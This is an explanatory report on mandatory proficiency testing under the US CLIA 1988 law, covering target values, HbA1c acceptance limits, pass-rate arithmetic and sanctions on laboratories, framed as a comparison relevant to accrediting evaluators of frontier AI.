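# Mandatory proficiency testing under CLIA 1988 and certification of assay manufacturers, and what each offers for accrediting evaluators of frontier AI

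## How clinical laboratories came under federal law, and who answers for a wrong result

The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) are the main US federal law on medical laboratory testing. They cover nearly every facility that examines blood, urine, tissue or other human material to diagnose or treat disease, from hospital laboratories that run millions of tests a year to doctors' offices that run fewer than 2,000. Their best-known requirement is proficiency testing (PT). Several times a year, an outside program sends a laboratory samples whose values the laboratory does not know, then grades the laboratory's results. A laboratory that keeps failing can lose its permission to operate.

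CLIA places no requirements on the companies that make the instruments and chemicals that laboratories use. Accuracy requirements for those companies came first from voluntary certification and later from medical device law. Organizations that test frontier AI models, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, also produce results that other people rely on, often with software that someone else built. Anyone who wants to accredit these organizations has to decide whether to put the accuracy requirement on the tester, on the supplier of its tools, or on both.

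### One blood test, two places for an error

Hemoglobin A1c (HbA1c) is the percentage of a person's hemoglobin that has sugar attached. It reflects average blood sugar over roughly three months, and doctors use it to monitor diabetes. Suppose a doctor orders the test for a patient whose true value is 7.0 percent. A nurse draws a tube of blood and labels it. At the laboratory, a technician logs the tube in and loads it onto an instrument, which mixes the blood with reagents and converts the resulting signal into a number. Someone checks that number and sends it to the doctor, who decides whether to change the patient's medication.

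HbA1c is the analyte, the substance that the laboratory measures. The assay consists of the instrument, the reagents and the instructions for using them. *Laboratory Requirements* (eCFR, 1990), the federal rules that implement CLIA, calls this a "test system". Laboratories usually buy the assay from a manufacturer as a package.

If the laboratory runs the patient's blood three times and gets 7.1, 7.3 and 7.5, the average is 7.3, which is 0.3 above the true value. A consistent error in one direction is called bias, and here it is about 4 percent of the true value. The scatter around the average is called imprecision. Laboratories express it as a coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the average, which here is 0.2 divided by 7.3, or 2.7 percent. Three runs are too few to estimate either bias or imprecision reliably. Averaging repeated tests reduces the effect of imprecision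 but not bias.

Results vary between laboratories as well as within them, sometimes widely. In *Mark Gary Hertzberg, M.D., P.C. v. Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (HHS Civil Remedies Division, 2001), a dispute over a Michigan laboratory's certificate, the technical director of a proficiency testing program gave evidence that he would expect laboratories using manual methods for cholesterol and triglycerides to differ by 10 to 20 percent. For one triglyceride sample in 1998, the program accepted any result from 140 to 233.

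The extra 0.3 in the HbA1c result could have come from the laboratory or from the manufacturer. A technician may have stored the reagents badly or made a mistake in calibration, the step that ties the instrument's signal to known concentrations. In that case, another laboratory with the same instrument would report something nearer 7.0. But if the manufacturer set the assay slightly high before shipping it, every customer will report about 7.3, and retraining laboratory staff won't correct the error.

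PT is much better at finding careless laboratories than biased products. Many programs grade a laboratory against the average of its peer group, the laboratories that use similar instruments, methods or reagents. If the peers all read 7.3, then 7.3 earns full marks, whatever the true value. *Review of Proficiency Testing Services for Clinical Laboratories in the United States* (Peterson, Hill and colleagues, 2008), a study for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gave HbA1c and LDL cholesterol as examples of this problem. For both, several methods on the market showed a bias against the reference method, the most trustworthy measurement available. According to the study, the consequences could be substantial when a doctor is tracking a patient's response to treatment. A patient who switches to a laboratory with a different instrument could seem to get better or worse without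 any change in blood sugar.

This is why there are two levers. A laboratory-level lever is a requirement on the organization that performs the test, and mandatory PT is the leading example. A manufacturer-level lever is a requirement on the assay's supplier, such as a certificate showing that its product agrees with a reference laboratory on a shared set of samples. Some errors get past both. If a nurse mislabels a tube, the instrument will return an accurate value for the wrong person, and PT does not normally examine steps before or after the analysis itself.

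### From the 1967 act to the 1988 amendments

Long before Congress took an interest, laboratory professionals knew that results differed between laboratories. In 1946, as Peterson and colleagues recount, volunteer laboratories in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware ran blood chemistry and hemoglobin tests on 12 samples. Their results differed substantially, and most were unsatisfactory. The College of American Pathologists (CAP), a professional body, responded by setting up the first voluntary proficiency testing program.

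Federal regulation followed in the 1960s through two overlapping programs. Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, set conditions for the laboratories it paid. The Clinical Laboratories Improvement Act of 1967 required a federal license for laboratories that received specimens across state lines. Neither covered most doctors' offices that tested their own patients' blood. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Quality Assurance and Disciplinary Action for Independent Clinical Laboratories* (1989) put the number of federally regulated laboratories at about 12,000. State law filled few of the gaps, since only about half the states had licensing laws and half had no standards beyond the federal ones.

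Many of these laboratories already had to take part in PT, but there was no national standard for scoring it, so the passing mark depended on the state. Failing also rarely had consequences. The Inspector General found that Medicare terminated 78 laboratories in whole or in part from 1985 through 1987, and only 22 of those lost approval in a specialty because of poor PT results.

Congress took up the issue because of the Pap smear, in which a technologist looks at cervical cells under a microscope for signs of cancer. A 1987 *Wall Street Journal* article alleged that the test missed cancer or abnormal cells 20 to 40 percent of the time. A television documentary that December described technologists who had to screen two or three times the recommended number of slides a day. Congress held hearings in the spring and summer of 1988, where witnesses blamed overworked and unqualified staff, as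 the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported. A misread slide is an error by laboratory staff, which may help explain why the resulting law is aimed at laboratories. According to a history by the New Mexico Department of Health, the hearings also raised doubts about cholesterol screening, where the assay itself can be at fault.

The Reagan administration said in its *Statement of Administration Policy* (1988) that it could reach the same goals by regulation and had proposed a rule in August, but that it would not object to the House bill. The *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988* became law on October 31 and are codified at 42 U.S.C. 263a. They replaced the patchwork of earlier rules with a single set of standards for all laboratories, whether or not they operated across state lines or billed Medicare. The main implementing rules did not come out until February 1992.

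### Why Congress put proficiency testing at the center

The House committee that reported the bill believed that proficiency testing "should be the central element in determining a laboratory's competence", in a passage an administrative judge later quoted in the HHS Departmental Appeals Board's *Long Medical Laboratory v. Health Care Financing Administration* (1994). The committee reasoned that proficiency testing purports to measure actual test outcomes, while other checks only gauge the potential for accurate ones. An inspector can confirm that the staff hold the right degrees, that the refrigerator is cold and that the calibration log is up to date. These conditions make a correct HbA1c result more likely, but they don't establish that the laboratory gets the right result when it tests a blood sample.

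One part of this reasoning has held up fairly well. For *Clinical Lab Quality* (2006), the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, tried to compare laboratory quality across inspecting bodies but found their inspection findings too different to compare. Proficiency testing results were the only available data that allowed a uniform comparison.

The committee's word "purports" still matters, because PT measures a laboratory's real outcomes only under two conditions. The first is that staff handle the samples as they would a patient's. The committee had heard of laboratories that ran PT samples repeatedly, gave them to their best people or sent them elsewhere, as the HHS Appellate Division's *White Lake Family Medicine, P.C. v. Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2004) recounts. The statute therefore requires every laboratory subject to PT to agree to treat the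 samples in the same manner as patient specimens. The second condition is that the target value be close to the truth, which grading by peer group does not guarantee.

Congress kept the older checks in the statute, namely staff qualifications, internal quality control and inspections. Peterson and colleagues describe proficiency testing as one of three pillars of quality assurance, alongside qualified personnel and good laboratory practice.

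### The certificate, and the money attached to it

Enforcement depends on a certificate. Under the statute, no one may solicit or accept human material for testing unless the laboratory holds a certificate covering that category of test. The certificate, which the judge in *Long Medical Laboratory* described as, in effect, a license, lasts up to two years. The rules do not cover purely forensic testing or research that reports no patient-specific results.

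The certificate a laboratory needs depends mainly on whether its tests are waived. Waived tests are simple ones that, in the statute's words, have "an insignificant risk of an erroneous result", and they include tests cleared for home use. A laboratory that performs only waived tests can get a certificate of waiver just by applying, and faces no routine inspection or PT. All other tests are nonwaived, and the rules class them as moderate or high complexity. A laboratory starting nonwaived work gets a registration certificate, which lets it operate until it is inspected. It then gets a certificate of compliance if a government inspection finds that it meets the conditions, or a certificate of accreditation if it has satisfied an approved private body. A fifth type of certificate covers doctors, dentists and similar practitioners who examine specimens under a microscope during a patient's visit.

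Waived status applies to the test system rather than the analyte. Some desktop HbA1c devices are waived but the large analyzers in hospital laboratories are not, so two laboratories measuring HbA1c in the same patient can face quite different rules. A waived laboratory's main duty is to follow the manufacturer's instructions, so in practice granting a waiver means trusting the product.

Most laboratories are now exempt from routine inspection. Of the roughly 193,000 laboratories GAO counted in December 2005, 81 percent performed only waived tests or the microscope procedures. The share subject to inspection and PT had fallen from about 30 percent in 1998 to 19 percent, or some 36,000 laboratories. The number was almost the same in January 2020, at 35,967, according to CMS's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing Regulations* (2022). Peterson and colleagues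 regard the waiver as one of the most conspicuous limitations of the US approach. They give the example of blood glucose, the most common waived test, where a wrong reading could lead a clinician to give or withhold diabetes medication. The working group behind their report recommended PT for waived laboratories too, which would require a change in the statute.

Even for nonwaived work, PT is required only for analytes on a federal list. For the rest, a laboratory must verify its own accuracy at least twice a year. HbA1c was not in routine use when the first list appeared in 1992, and was added only by the 2022 rule.

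A laboratory that loses its CLIA certificate also loses its Medicare income, because the government cancels its Medicare approval when it revokes the certificate. Federal rules set the same requirements for both, as Gorsuch (2009) wrote for a federal appeals court in *Wade Pediatrics v. Department of Health and Human Services*. For many laboratories this is a heavy penalty, because laboratory tests are among the procedures that providers bill to Medicare most often. But the penalty works only if the payment office stops the payments. The Inspector General found that three of the 37 laboratories Medicare terminated in 1987 went on receiving payments without interruption.

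### Who does what

Congress gave responsibility for CLIA to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who divided the work among three agencies. States and private nonprofits do much of the daily work. The table's 2005 counts come from GAO, and its 2007 counts come from Peterson and colleagues.

| Body | Role |
|---|---|
| Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), formerly the Health Care Financing Administration | Runs the program: develops the rules, issues certificates, approves PT programs and accrediting organizations, monitors PT results and imposes sanctions |
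| CDC | Gives CMS scientific and technical support and manages the program's advisory committee |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Reviews new test systems under device law and decides their complexity category; has no direct responsibility for PT |
| State survey agencies | Inspect laboratories against the CLIA rules under agreements with CMS |
| Exempt states (New York and Washington in 2005) | License laboratories under their own rules, which CMS has judged at least equivalent |
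| Accrediting organizations (six in 2005) | Inspect laboratories against their own standards, which CMS has judged at least equivalent |
| PT programs (15 in 2007) | Send out samples, grade the results and report them to the laboratory and to CMS |
| Manufacturers | Design and sell the assays; answer to FDA, with no duties under CLIA |

Two features of this arrangement matter to anyone who might copy it. Laboratories pay for the program through fees, and in most states they can choose whether a state agency or a private accreditor inspects them. Roles also overlap, since CAP both accredits laboratories and runs a large PT program, and many laboratories are its customers for both.

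As the last row of the table shows, CLIA regulates laboratories, not manufacturers. The statute places every duty on a "laboratory", which it defines as a facility that examines human material, and the enforcement rules define a "party" to a case as a laboratory. The laboratory director is the individual who answers for the results, and may delegate tasks but remains responsible for seeing that staff perform them properly. If the HbA1c instrument came from the factory reading 0.3 too high, the laboratory that bought it would still be responsible under CLIA.

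The laboratory can complain about such an instrument or buy a different one, which gives PT some indirect force over manufacturers. Peterson and colleagues cite evidence gathered by CAP that laboratories use PT data to compare methods, and that methods with a large relative bias tend to lose market share unless the manufacturer fixes them. But this pressure depends on buyers noticing a difference between products, so a bias shared by all the leading methods would not reduce any manufacturer's sales.

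## Setting and scoring a mandatory proficiency test

Whether PT catches a laboratory that reports HbA1c too high depends on what the program compares the result with and how much error it allows. Federal rules set both in two subparts of 42 CFR Part 493. Subpart H covers what laboratories must do and the scores they need, and Subpart I covers how PT programs choose samples and grade results.

### Enrollment and the samples

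Every laboratory that does nonwaived testing must enroll in an approved PT program for each specialty it wants on its certificate. The laboratory chooses and pays for the program, and must stay with it for a year before switching. Under the rules in the eCFR, it must also let the program send its scores to the government, which can make them public.

Only nonprofits, government agencies and agents acting for a state can run a proficiency testing program. The same restriction applies to any contractor that sets target values or grades results. Programs must reapply for approval every year and need at least 10 participating laboratories to keep offering an analyte. There were 11 programs when CMS prepared its 2022 update of the rules.

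For HbA1c, as for other routine chemistry, each testing event has at least five samples, spread across the range of values doctors see in patients. The program must ensure that samples "mimic actual patient specimens when possible", which leaves room for processed material. CAP uses whole blood in its main HbA1c survey. A company finds donors and pools their blood to reach the HbA1c levels CAP specifies, according to the July 2025 steering committee minutes of the National Glycohemoglobin Standardization Program (NGSP, 2025). NGSP certifies HbA1c assays and supplies the target values for CAP's survey.

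The statute requires laboratories to treat the samples like patient specimens, which means running them alongside regular patient work with the usual staff, methods and number of repeats. The analyst and the laboratory director both sign a statement that this was done. Laboratories may not share the samples or discuss the results with another laboratory before the deadline. PT applies only to the method that the laboratory mainly uses for patients at the time. If a hospital measures HbA1c on a large analyzer and keeps a second instrument as a backup, only the large analyzer has to be tested, and a fault in the backup won't affect the score.

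### Three events a year instead of four

Programs must hold at least three events a year at roughly equal intervals, which gives a laboratory 15 HbA1c samples a year. The statute calls for quarterly testing and allows less frequent testing only where technical and scientific considerations justify it for particular tests. In 2006 GAO concluded that CMS therefore had no authority to set three events a year for all tests.

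CMS replied that three events were "appropriate" and that it had settled on the number with CDC on technical and scientific grounds. When GAO asked for a record of that decision, it received a brief, undated narrative that weighed the costs and benefits of different intervals but did not analyze particular tests. The explanation CMS had published with the original rule was that fewer events would reduce the burden on laboratories and PT programs and give them a "needed respite". GAO seems to have the better legal argument, since CMS did not dispute its reading of the statute. CMS kept the schedule anyway, and three events are still the minimum.

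### Choosing the target value

A program needs a target value to grade a numerical result. The definition in 42 CFR 493.2 allows three, and the choice among them determines whether an error caused by the manufacturer's product counts against the laboratory.

| Target value | When a program may use it | Effect on a product that reads 4 percent high |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all participants, without outliers | Peer groups of 10 or more; the default for smaller groups | The bias shows, but less than fully, because the product's own users pull the mean up |
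| Mean from a definitive or reference method | Peer groups of 10 or more | The full 4 percent shows |
| Mean of the peer group | Peer groups of 10 or more, if no definitive or reference method is available | The bias disappears |

Outliers are results more than three standard deviations from the original mean. The program removes them and calculates the mean again.

The rule for small groups guards against unstable averages. If only six laboratories use an analyzer and one of them reads 12 percent high, that laboratory raises the group's mean by 2 percent. The program must therefore grade all six against the mean of all participants, unless it has acceptable scientific reasons not to. The definition also forbids peer groups based on reagent lots. If a manufacturer ships one bad batch, the laboratories that received it still share a peer group with the product's other users, so the error may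 show up.

Programs generally use peer groups to set target values for most analytes, even though the definition, read literally, makes the peer group a last resort. CMS acknowledged this practice in the 2022 rule after hearing from the programs.

There is a good reason to use peer groups. Programs often process samples so that they survive shipping, for example by freeze-drying them, and an assay may give different results on processed material than on fresh blood. Chemists call a sample commutable if every method responds to it as it would to a patient's specimen. If a sample is not commutable, comparing results with the reference value can penalize a laboratory for a quirk of the sample. The definition in force before the 2022 rule allowed peer groups where a method showed a bias "not observed with actual patient specimens".

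When a test gives a yes or no instead of a number, the program looks for agreement among at least 80 percent of either 10 or more referee laboratories (those with a year of satisfactory scores) or all participants. It must try both groups before it can leave a sample ungraded.

### Why a peer group hides a shared error

A peer group's mean contains any bias that its members share, so grading against it cancels that bias, however large. In the round of CAP's HbA1c survey published in August 2026, 205 laboratories used the Tosoh G8 analyzer, making them the third-largest group. Their average was too high on all five samples, by between 2.6 and 4.8 percent, according to figures in *College of American Pathologists (CAP) GH5 Survey Data* (Rohlfing, 2026), published for NGSP. On the highest sample, the reference value was 9.71 and the G8 laboratories averaged 10.18. A laboratory that reported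 10.18 would have matched its peer mean exactly, despite being 4.8 percent above the reference value.

The G8's bias is visible only because CAP switched in 2007 from grading HbA1c results against peer groups to grading them against reference values (accuracy-based grading). For the 2026 surveys, those values came from repeated measurements with eight certified reference methods.

A shared bias can cause harm. According to NGSP's committee minutes, results from one HbA1c product in the United Kingdom recently drifted high, which led to overdiagnosis of diabetes and expensive corrective work.

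### Setting the acceptance limit

The acceptance limit is how far a result may be above or below the target value and still count as correct. For HbA1c it is 8 percent, so if the target is 7.0, any result from 6.44 to 7.56 is acceptable.

Most limits are percentages, but some are fixed amounts, such as 0.3 mmol/L for potassium. Others combine the two, and the program applies whichever allows the larger error. The glucose limit, for example, is 8 percent or 6 mg/dL. At 200 mg/dL, 8 percent is 16 mg/dL, so the percentage applies. At 50 mg/dL, 8 percent is only 4 mg/dL, so the fixed amount applies. CMS reasons that a percentage can be needlessly strict at low concentrations, where instruments may not be able to measure more accurately and doctors may not need them to.

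Before the 2022 rule, many limits were three standard deviations of the participants' own results, so laboratories were in effect graded on a curve. The limit widened when results varied widely, and users of a very precise instrument faced a tighter limit than everyone else. CMS prefers fixed limits because they avoid both problems. Fixed limits are also the same in every program, so laboratories have less reason to look for a lenient one.

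CMS based the limits on biological variability, the natural variation in an analyte within one person and between people. Trials that compare patients' outcomes at different levels of accuracy would be the ideal basis, but they are seldom possible. The less an analyte naturally varies, the more accurately laboratories must measure it. CMS then tested candidate limits on real PT data, looking for ones that about 1 to 2 percent of laboratories would fail to meet on a given sample.

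CMS had biological data for 53 of the analytes for which it proposed percentage limits. For 34 of them, the proposed limit was at least as tight as the limit based on those data. For the other 19 it was looser because CMS did not expect current assays to meet the stricter limit, so those 19 limits reflect what manufacturers can deliver more than what patients need.

### The 80 percent mark, and the zero for staying away

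The program calculates a laboratory's score by dividing the number of acceptable results by the number of samples. A score below 80 percent is unsatisfactory, so with five samples a laboratory can miss at most one.

The laboratory also needs to score 80 percent across all its analytes in the subspecialty. A passing overall score doesn't make up for a failing score on one analyte. For example, a laboratory with 20 chemistry analytes reports 100 results per event, five for each analyte. If it gets all five HbA1c results wrong and everything else right, it scores 95 percent overall but still fails HbA1c with a score of zero.

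A few tests have a higher pass mark. It is 100 percent for blood typing and for checking that donated blood is compatible with a patient, and the 2022 rule extended this to detecting unexpected antibodies. For Pap smears, individuals are tested instead of laboratories, and each person who examines slides must score at least 90 percent on a 10-slide test each year. That testing began about 13 years after the 1992 rules, according to GAO, although concerns about Pap smears had prompted Congress to act.

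A laboratory scores zero if it skips an event or returns its results late. Without this rule, a laboratory that expected to fail could choose not to take part. The inspecting agency may excuse an absence only if the laboratory stopped testing patients during the event, told both the agency and the program before the deadline, and took part in the previous two events.

After an unsatisfactory event for any other reason, the laboratory must get whatever training or technical help it needs to fix the problem, and keep a record for two years. Two unsatisfactory events in a row, or two out of three, make the laboratory's performance "unsuccessful", which exposes it to sanctions.

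### What the 2022 rule changed

CMS published the rule in July 2022, and laboratories have had to meet it since January 1, 2025.

The statute requires PT for every laboratory test unless the government decides that a proficiency test "cannot reasonably be developed". CMS read this as permission to weigh costs against benefits. It started with 199 unlisted analytes for which at least three programs already sold PT. It kept those that US laboratories run at least 500,000 times a year, plus a few rarer ones that matter clinically, which left 73. CMS then reviewed clinical guidelines and other signs of medical importance, and cut the list to 34. Finally, it dropped those for which suitable samples would be too costly or too hard to make, and proposed to add the remaining 29.

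An analyte could be left out because its methods were not standardized enough to support PT, and CMS cited vitamin D, one of the candidates, as an example. This reason is awkward, because poor agreement between methods is also a reason to check a test.

Besides HbA1c, the additions include LDL cholesterol, prostate-specific antigen and troponin, which doctors use to diagnose heart attacks. CMS proposed to remove five analytes that laboratories now seldom test, and all five are off the list. Four are the older drugs ethosuximide, quinidine, primidone and procainamide. The fifth, LDH isoenzymes, is a heart test that troponin has largely replaced.

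The rule also tightened many existing limits. The examples below come from a guide that CAP prepared for its customers.

| Analyte | Limit before 2025 | Limit since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 10% or 6 mg/dL | 8% or 6 mg/dL |
| Triglycerides | 25% | 15% |
| Hemoglobin | 7% | 4% |
| Potassium | 0.5 mmol/L | 0.3 mmol/L |
| Thyroid-stimulating hormone | 3 standard deviations | 20% or 0.2 mIU/L |
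| HbA1c | No federal limit; CAP used 6% | 8% |

### The dispute over the HbA1c limit

For laboratories in CAP's survey, the HbA1c limit moved in the opposite direction from the other limits in the table. When CAP started accuracy-based grading in 2007, its limit was 15 percent and 99 percent of laboratories passed. CAP then lowered the limit in steps, reaching 6 percent in 2014. In 2019, CMS originally proposed a limit of 10 percent, which alarmed people who had spent years tightening the standard.

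Nearly all of the 107 comments that CMS received on HbA1c opposed a looser limit, according to the minutes of NGSP's July 2025 forum for manufacturers (NGSP, 2025). Genzen and Sacks (2024), two members of CAP's chemistry committee, explained that a 10 percent limit felt to many like a step backward because more than 95 percent of participants were already passing at 6 percent. They added that manufacturers have to meet a stricter limit of 5 percent to get their assays certified.

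CMS settled on 8 percent. Genzen and Sacks report that CMS's simulations had shown laboratories doing worse on non-commutable samples, and that CMS wanted one limit for all programs, whatever material they used. According to the NGSP minutes, CMS accepted that accuracy had improved but worried that tighter criteria would "limit access to testing". Both accounts come from critics of the decision, and Sacks also chairs NGSP's steering committee.

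The argument about samples is based on a real problem, since a laboratory shouldn't fail because of how someone prepared a vial. But it applies only to bad samples, and the single limit forces programs with good samples to grade leniently too. CMS could have set a stricter limit for whole blood, but laboratories would then have had a reason to choose a program that used processed material, and CMS wants to discourage that kind of shopping around. Whole blood also doesn't keep as well. CAP itself sends freeze-dried material to more than 425 mostly foreign laboratories because of shipping difficulties.

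The worry about access depends on how many laboratories would fail under a 6 percent limit. The NGSP minutes and Rohlfing's two survey reports for 2026 give the share of results that fell outside that limit.

| CAP survey | Results outside 6 percent, by sample | Worst-performing product |
|---|---|---|
| First of 2025 | 1.2 to 3.2% | 11.5% |
| First of 2026 | 1.5 to 3.0% | 22.7% |
| Second of 2026 | 1.2 to 3.2% | 18.7% |

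These are shares of results, and a laboratory fails an event only if it misses at least two of the five samples. If 3 percent of results missed the limit at random, fewer than 1 percent of laboratories would fail. The true figure is probably higher, because the misses cluster among users of a few products. The survey reports give no failure rates for the 8 percent limit, but they cannot be higher than those for the 6 percent limit, since any result within 6 percent is also within 8.

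The risk to access therefore looks small overall and falls mainly on laboratories that bought a poorly performing product. They could switch products, though that costs money. Many desktop devices in doctors' offices are waived, so their users do not have to pass PT, whatever the limit.

As a PT program, CAP must grade HbA1c at the federal limit of 8 percent and can't fail a laboratory that meets it, but as an accrediting organization it can ask for more and has kept its own limit of 6 percent. Its reports now show each laboratory's results against both limits. Laboratories that CAP accredits and that take part in its main HbA1c survey must pass at 6 percent or document what they did about the misses (NGSP, 2026). A result that is 7 percent off therefore requires follow-up by the laboratory but does not count against it under CLIA. Sacks told the 2025 meetings he was surprised that no laboratory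 had called CAP about the change. One likely reason is that CAP's customers had been working to 6 percent since 2014.

### What two percentage points do to a biased laboratory

For some laboratories, whether the acceptance limit is 6 or 8 percent decides the outcome. Suppose a laboratory's HbA1c results run 6 percent high with a CV of 2 percent, its errors are normally distributed and independent across samples, and the program grades against a reference value. On a sample with a true value of 7.0, the laboratory's results center on 7.42, with a standard deviation of 0.14.

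Under the 8 percent limit the highest acceptable result is 7.56, one standard deviation above the laboratory's average. In a normal distribution, 84.1 percent of values fall below that point. The lower limit is seven standard deviations away and makes no practical difference. The chance *p* of an acceptable result is therefore 0.841. The laboratory passes the event if all five results are acceptable or if exactly four are, and there are five ways to miss just one:

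P(pass) = *p*⁵ + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) = 0.422 + 0.397 = 0.819

The laboratory therefore passes about 82 percent of the time. Under the 6 percent limit, the highest acceptable result is 7.42, which is the laboratory's average, so half its results miss. With *p* at 0.5, the same formula gives a pass rate of 0.031 + 0.156, or about 19 percent.

With a bias of 3 percent, the results center on 7.21. This is 2.5 standard deviations from the 8 percent limit and 1.5 from the 6 percent limit, so the laboratory will usually pass under either.

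| Laboratory's bias | Target value | Limit | Chance that one result is acceptable | Chance of passing the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | Reference method | 8% | 84.1% | 82% |
| 6% | Reference method | 6% | 50.0% | 19% |
| 3% | Reference method | 8% | 99.4% | Over 99% |
| 3% | Reference method | 6% | 93.3% | 96% |
| 6%, shared by all its peers | Peer group mean | 6% | 99.7% | Over 99% |

The tighter limit works as a good test should, because it catches most laboratories with a large bias and has little effect on those with a moderate one. The choice of target value matters even more, as the last row shows. If the bias comes from the product and the program grades against a peer group, the laboratory is almost certain to pass, even under the tighter limit.

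The weakest assumption is that the errors are independent. A laboratory often runs all five samples on one instrument on the same day, so its errors tend to be correlated. If they were perfectly correlated, the laboratory with the 6 percent bias would pass 84 percent of events under the 8 percent limit and 50 percent under the 6 percent limit. The stricter limit would still catch the bias far more often, but the gap between the two limits would be narrower than with independent errors.

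Biases of this size occur in practice. In the first survey of 2026, Rohlfing listed 42 laboratories that used the Siemens Dimension Vista. On two of the five samples, their average was almost 6 percent too low, with CVs of 1.5 and 2.0 percent. If their results were normally distributed, nearly half missed the 6 percent limit on each sample, but only about 7 and 12 percent missed the 8 percent limit. Their average was within 4 percent of the target on the other three samples, so most of these laboratories probably passed the event under either limit.

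One failed event does not make a laboratory unsuccessful, since that takes two failures out of three. Under the 8 percent limit, the laboratory with the 6 percent bias fails any one event with probability *q* = 0.181. The chance that it fails at least two of its three events in a year is:

3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³ = 0.080 + 0.006 = 0.086

That is about 9 percent, compared with 91 percent under the 6 percent limit. The fourth event that GAO wanted would raise the 9 percent to about 13. Over the six events of a two-year certificate, a laboratory that reads every patient's HbA1c 6 percent too high has about a 21 percent chance of becoming unsuccessful, so it will probably reach its next renewal without its HbA1c scores exposing it to a sanction.

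## From a failed test to a lost certificate

A laboratory that becomes unsuccessful in PT rarely loses its whole certificate. CMS usually asks for training first. If the failures continue, CMS can impose sanctions. The usual sanction bars the laboratory from running the test it failed but lets it continue its other work.

### One laboratory, step by step

Suppose a state agency inspects the laboratory whose HbA1c results run 6 percent high, and the laboratory's PT program holds events every March, July and November. The dates are hypothetical, but the steps and minimum periods come from the current rules in the eCFR.

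In March 2025, two of the laboratory's five HbA1c results miss the 8 percent limit, so it scores 60 percent, which is unsatisfactory. The laboratory retrains its staff and keeps a record of what it did, and CMS takes no action. In July all five results are acceptable. In November the laboratory scores 60 percent again. It has now failed two events out of three, which makes its performance unsuccessful.

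The second failure puts the laboratory in breach of a CLIA condition. Conditions are the broad requirements in CLIA's rules, and each has detailed standards under it. Breaking a condition is a "condition-level deficiency", which is the serious kind and the usual ground for sanctions. Because successful participation in PT is itself a condition, CMS can act on the scores without waiting for an inspection.

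In December the state agency carries out a desk review, checking the scores and the laboratory's records without visiting. The laboratory pays for the time this takes, and can lose its certificate if it doesn't pay. GAO reported that some states were so short of staff that they left PT failures until the next inspection, and inspections are normally two years apart. In CMS's 2004 assessment of the state agencies, desk reviews were among the three areas where states most often had to submit a plan to improve.

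Because this is the laboratory's first unsuccessful performance, CMS may order training or technical assistance in January 2026 instead of sanctions. The rules rule out this lenient treatment in three situations:

- Patients are in immediate jeopardy, meaning that the problem has caused serious injury, harm or death, or is likely to.
- The laboratory has not given satisfactory evidence that it took steps to correct the problem.
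- The laboratory has a poor compliance history.

If none of these applies and the laboratory sends a technician on a training course, the course will not correct a bias that comes from the assay.

In March 2026 the laboratory scores 40 percent, its second failed event in a row, and this is no longer a first unsuccessful performance. On April 15 CMS proposes to limit the certificate to exclude HbA1c and to suspend the related Medicare payments. The laboratory has at least 10 days to respond. On May 1 CMS sends its final notice, and the sanctions can take effect 15 days later, on May 16. If there were immediate jeopardy, five days' notice would be enough. By then, 14 months have passed since the first failed event, and the laboratory has been reporting HbA1c results 6 percent too high throughout.

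To be reinstated for HbA1c, the laboratory must wait at least six months, until November 16 at the earliest, and pass two consecutive events, one of which may take place on site. A laboratory that gives up the test voluntarily must also pass two consecutive events before CMS will consider reinstating it.

Under the federal limit, passing two events in a row is weak evidence that a laboratory has fixed its HbA1c bias. On the earlier assumptions, a laboratory with an uncorrected 6 percent bias has a 67 percent chance (0.819²) of doing so. Under a 6 percent limit, that chance would be less than 4 percent.

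### A Maryland laboratory, 1997 to 2002

Real cases can take much longer. The Department of Health and Human Services' *St. Charles Health Care v. Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2002) concerned a laboratory in Waldorf, Maryland, that had unsatisfactory PT scores every year from 1997 to 2000 in hematology and in Gram staining, a dye test for identifying bacteria.

The state inspected the laboratory in November 1998 and asked for a plan of correction in January 1999. The laboratory replied that it would send samples to another laboratory when in doubt, and the state rejected this in March. A federal surveyor found the same deficiencies as the state in February and also asked for a plan in March. The next request in the judge's account came in June 2000, about 15 months later. The laboratory answered that the doctors would do the Gram stains and the proficiency testing themselves,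 or else it would stop doing Gram stains.

On August 18, 2000, CMS proposed to suspend the laboratory's certificate and cancel its Medicare approval. A week later the laboratory said it had decided to stop performing Gram stains. CMS rejected this as a remedy, and on October 6 it told the laboratory that both sanctions were in force. The judge upheld them on November 27, 2002, more than four years after the failures began.

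The laboratory argued that CMS should have used a milder sanction. The judge replied that the choice belonged to CMS and that he had no authority to direct it. He also held that opting out of PT was not an acceptable plan of correction. The laboratory had failed hematology as well, and dropping Gram stains would not have fixed that, so CMS's refusal was less harsh than it may look.

### The available sanctions

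CMS can impose alternative sanctions, which put pressure on a laboratory while it keeps its certificate, or principal sanctions, which take away some or all of its right to test patients or bill Medicare. It can also combine the two. The table shows which sanctions an appeal delays.

| Sanction | Group | Effect | Does an appeal delay it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed plan of correction | Alternative | CMS orders specific corrections by specific dates | No |
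| State onsite monitoring | Alternative | A state monitor checks progress at the laboratory's expense, but cannot run the laboratory | No |
| Civil money penalty | Alternative | A fine for each day or each violation | The fine accrues, but payment waits for the decision |
| Suspension of Medicare payments | Alternative | Stops some or all payments for up to 12 months | No |
| Limitation of the certificate | Principal | Bars particular tests or specialties | Usually |
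| Suspension of the certificate | Principal | Stops all testing | Usually |
| Revocation of the certificate | Principal | Ends the certificate and generally bars the owner and operator from running any laboratory for two years | Always |
| Cancellation of Medicare approval | Principal | Ends Medicare payment | No |

The base amount of a fine is $50 to $3,000 per day or violation, or $3,050 to $10,000 if there is immediate jeopardy. The government adjusts these amounts for inflation every year in 45 CFR Part 102, so current fines are higher. At the base rates, a laboratory that takes 60 days to fix a problem without immediate jeopardy could owe from $3,000 to $180,000. CMS sets the rate by considering how serious the problem is, how long it has lasted, and the laboratory's record and intent. It can reduce the fine by 35 percent if the laboratory doesn't request a hearing.

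A laboratory under alternative sanctions has 12 months from the last day of the inspection to correct a condition-level deficiency. If it does not, CMS cancels its Medicare approval. If a further visit confirms that the problem remains, CMS also proposes action against the certificate.

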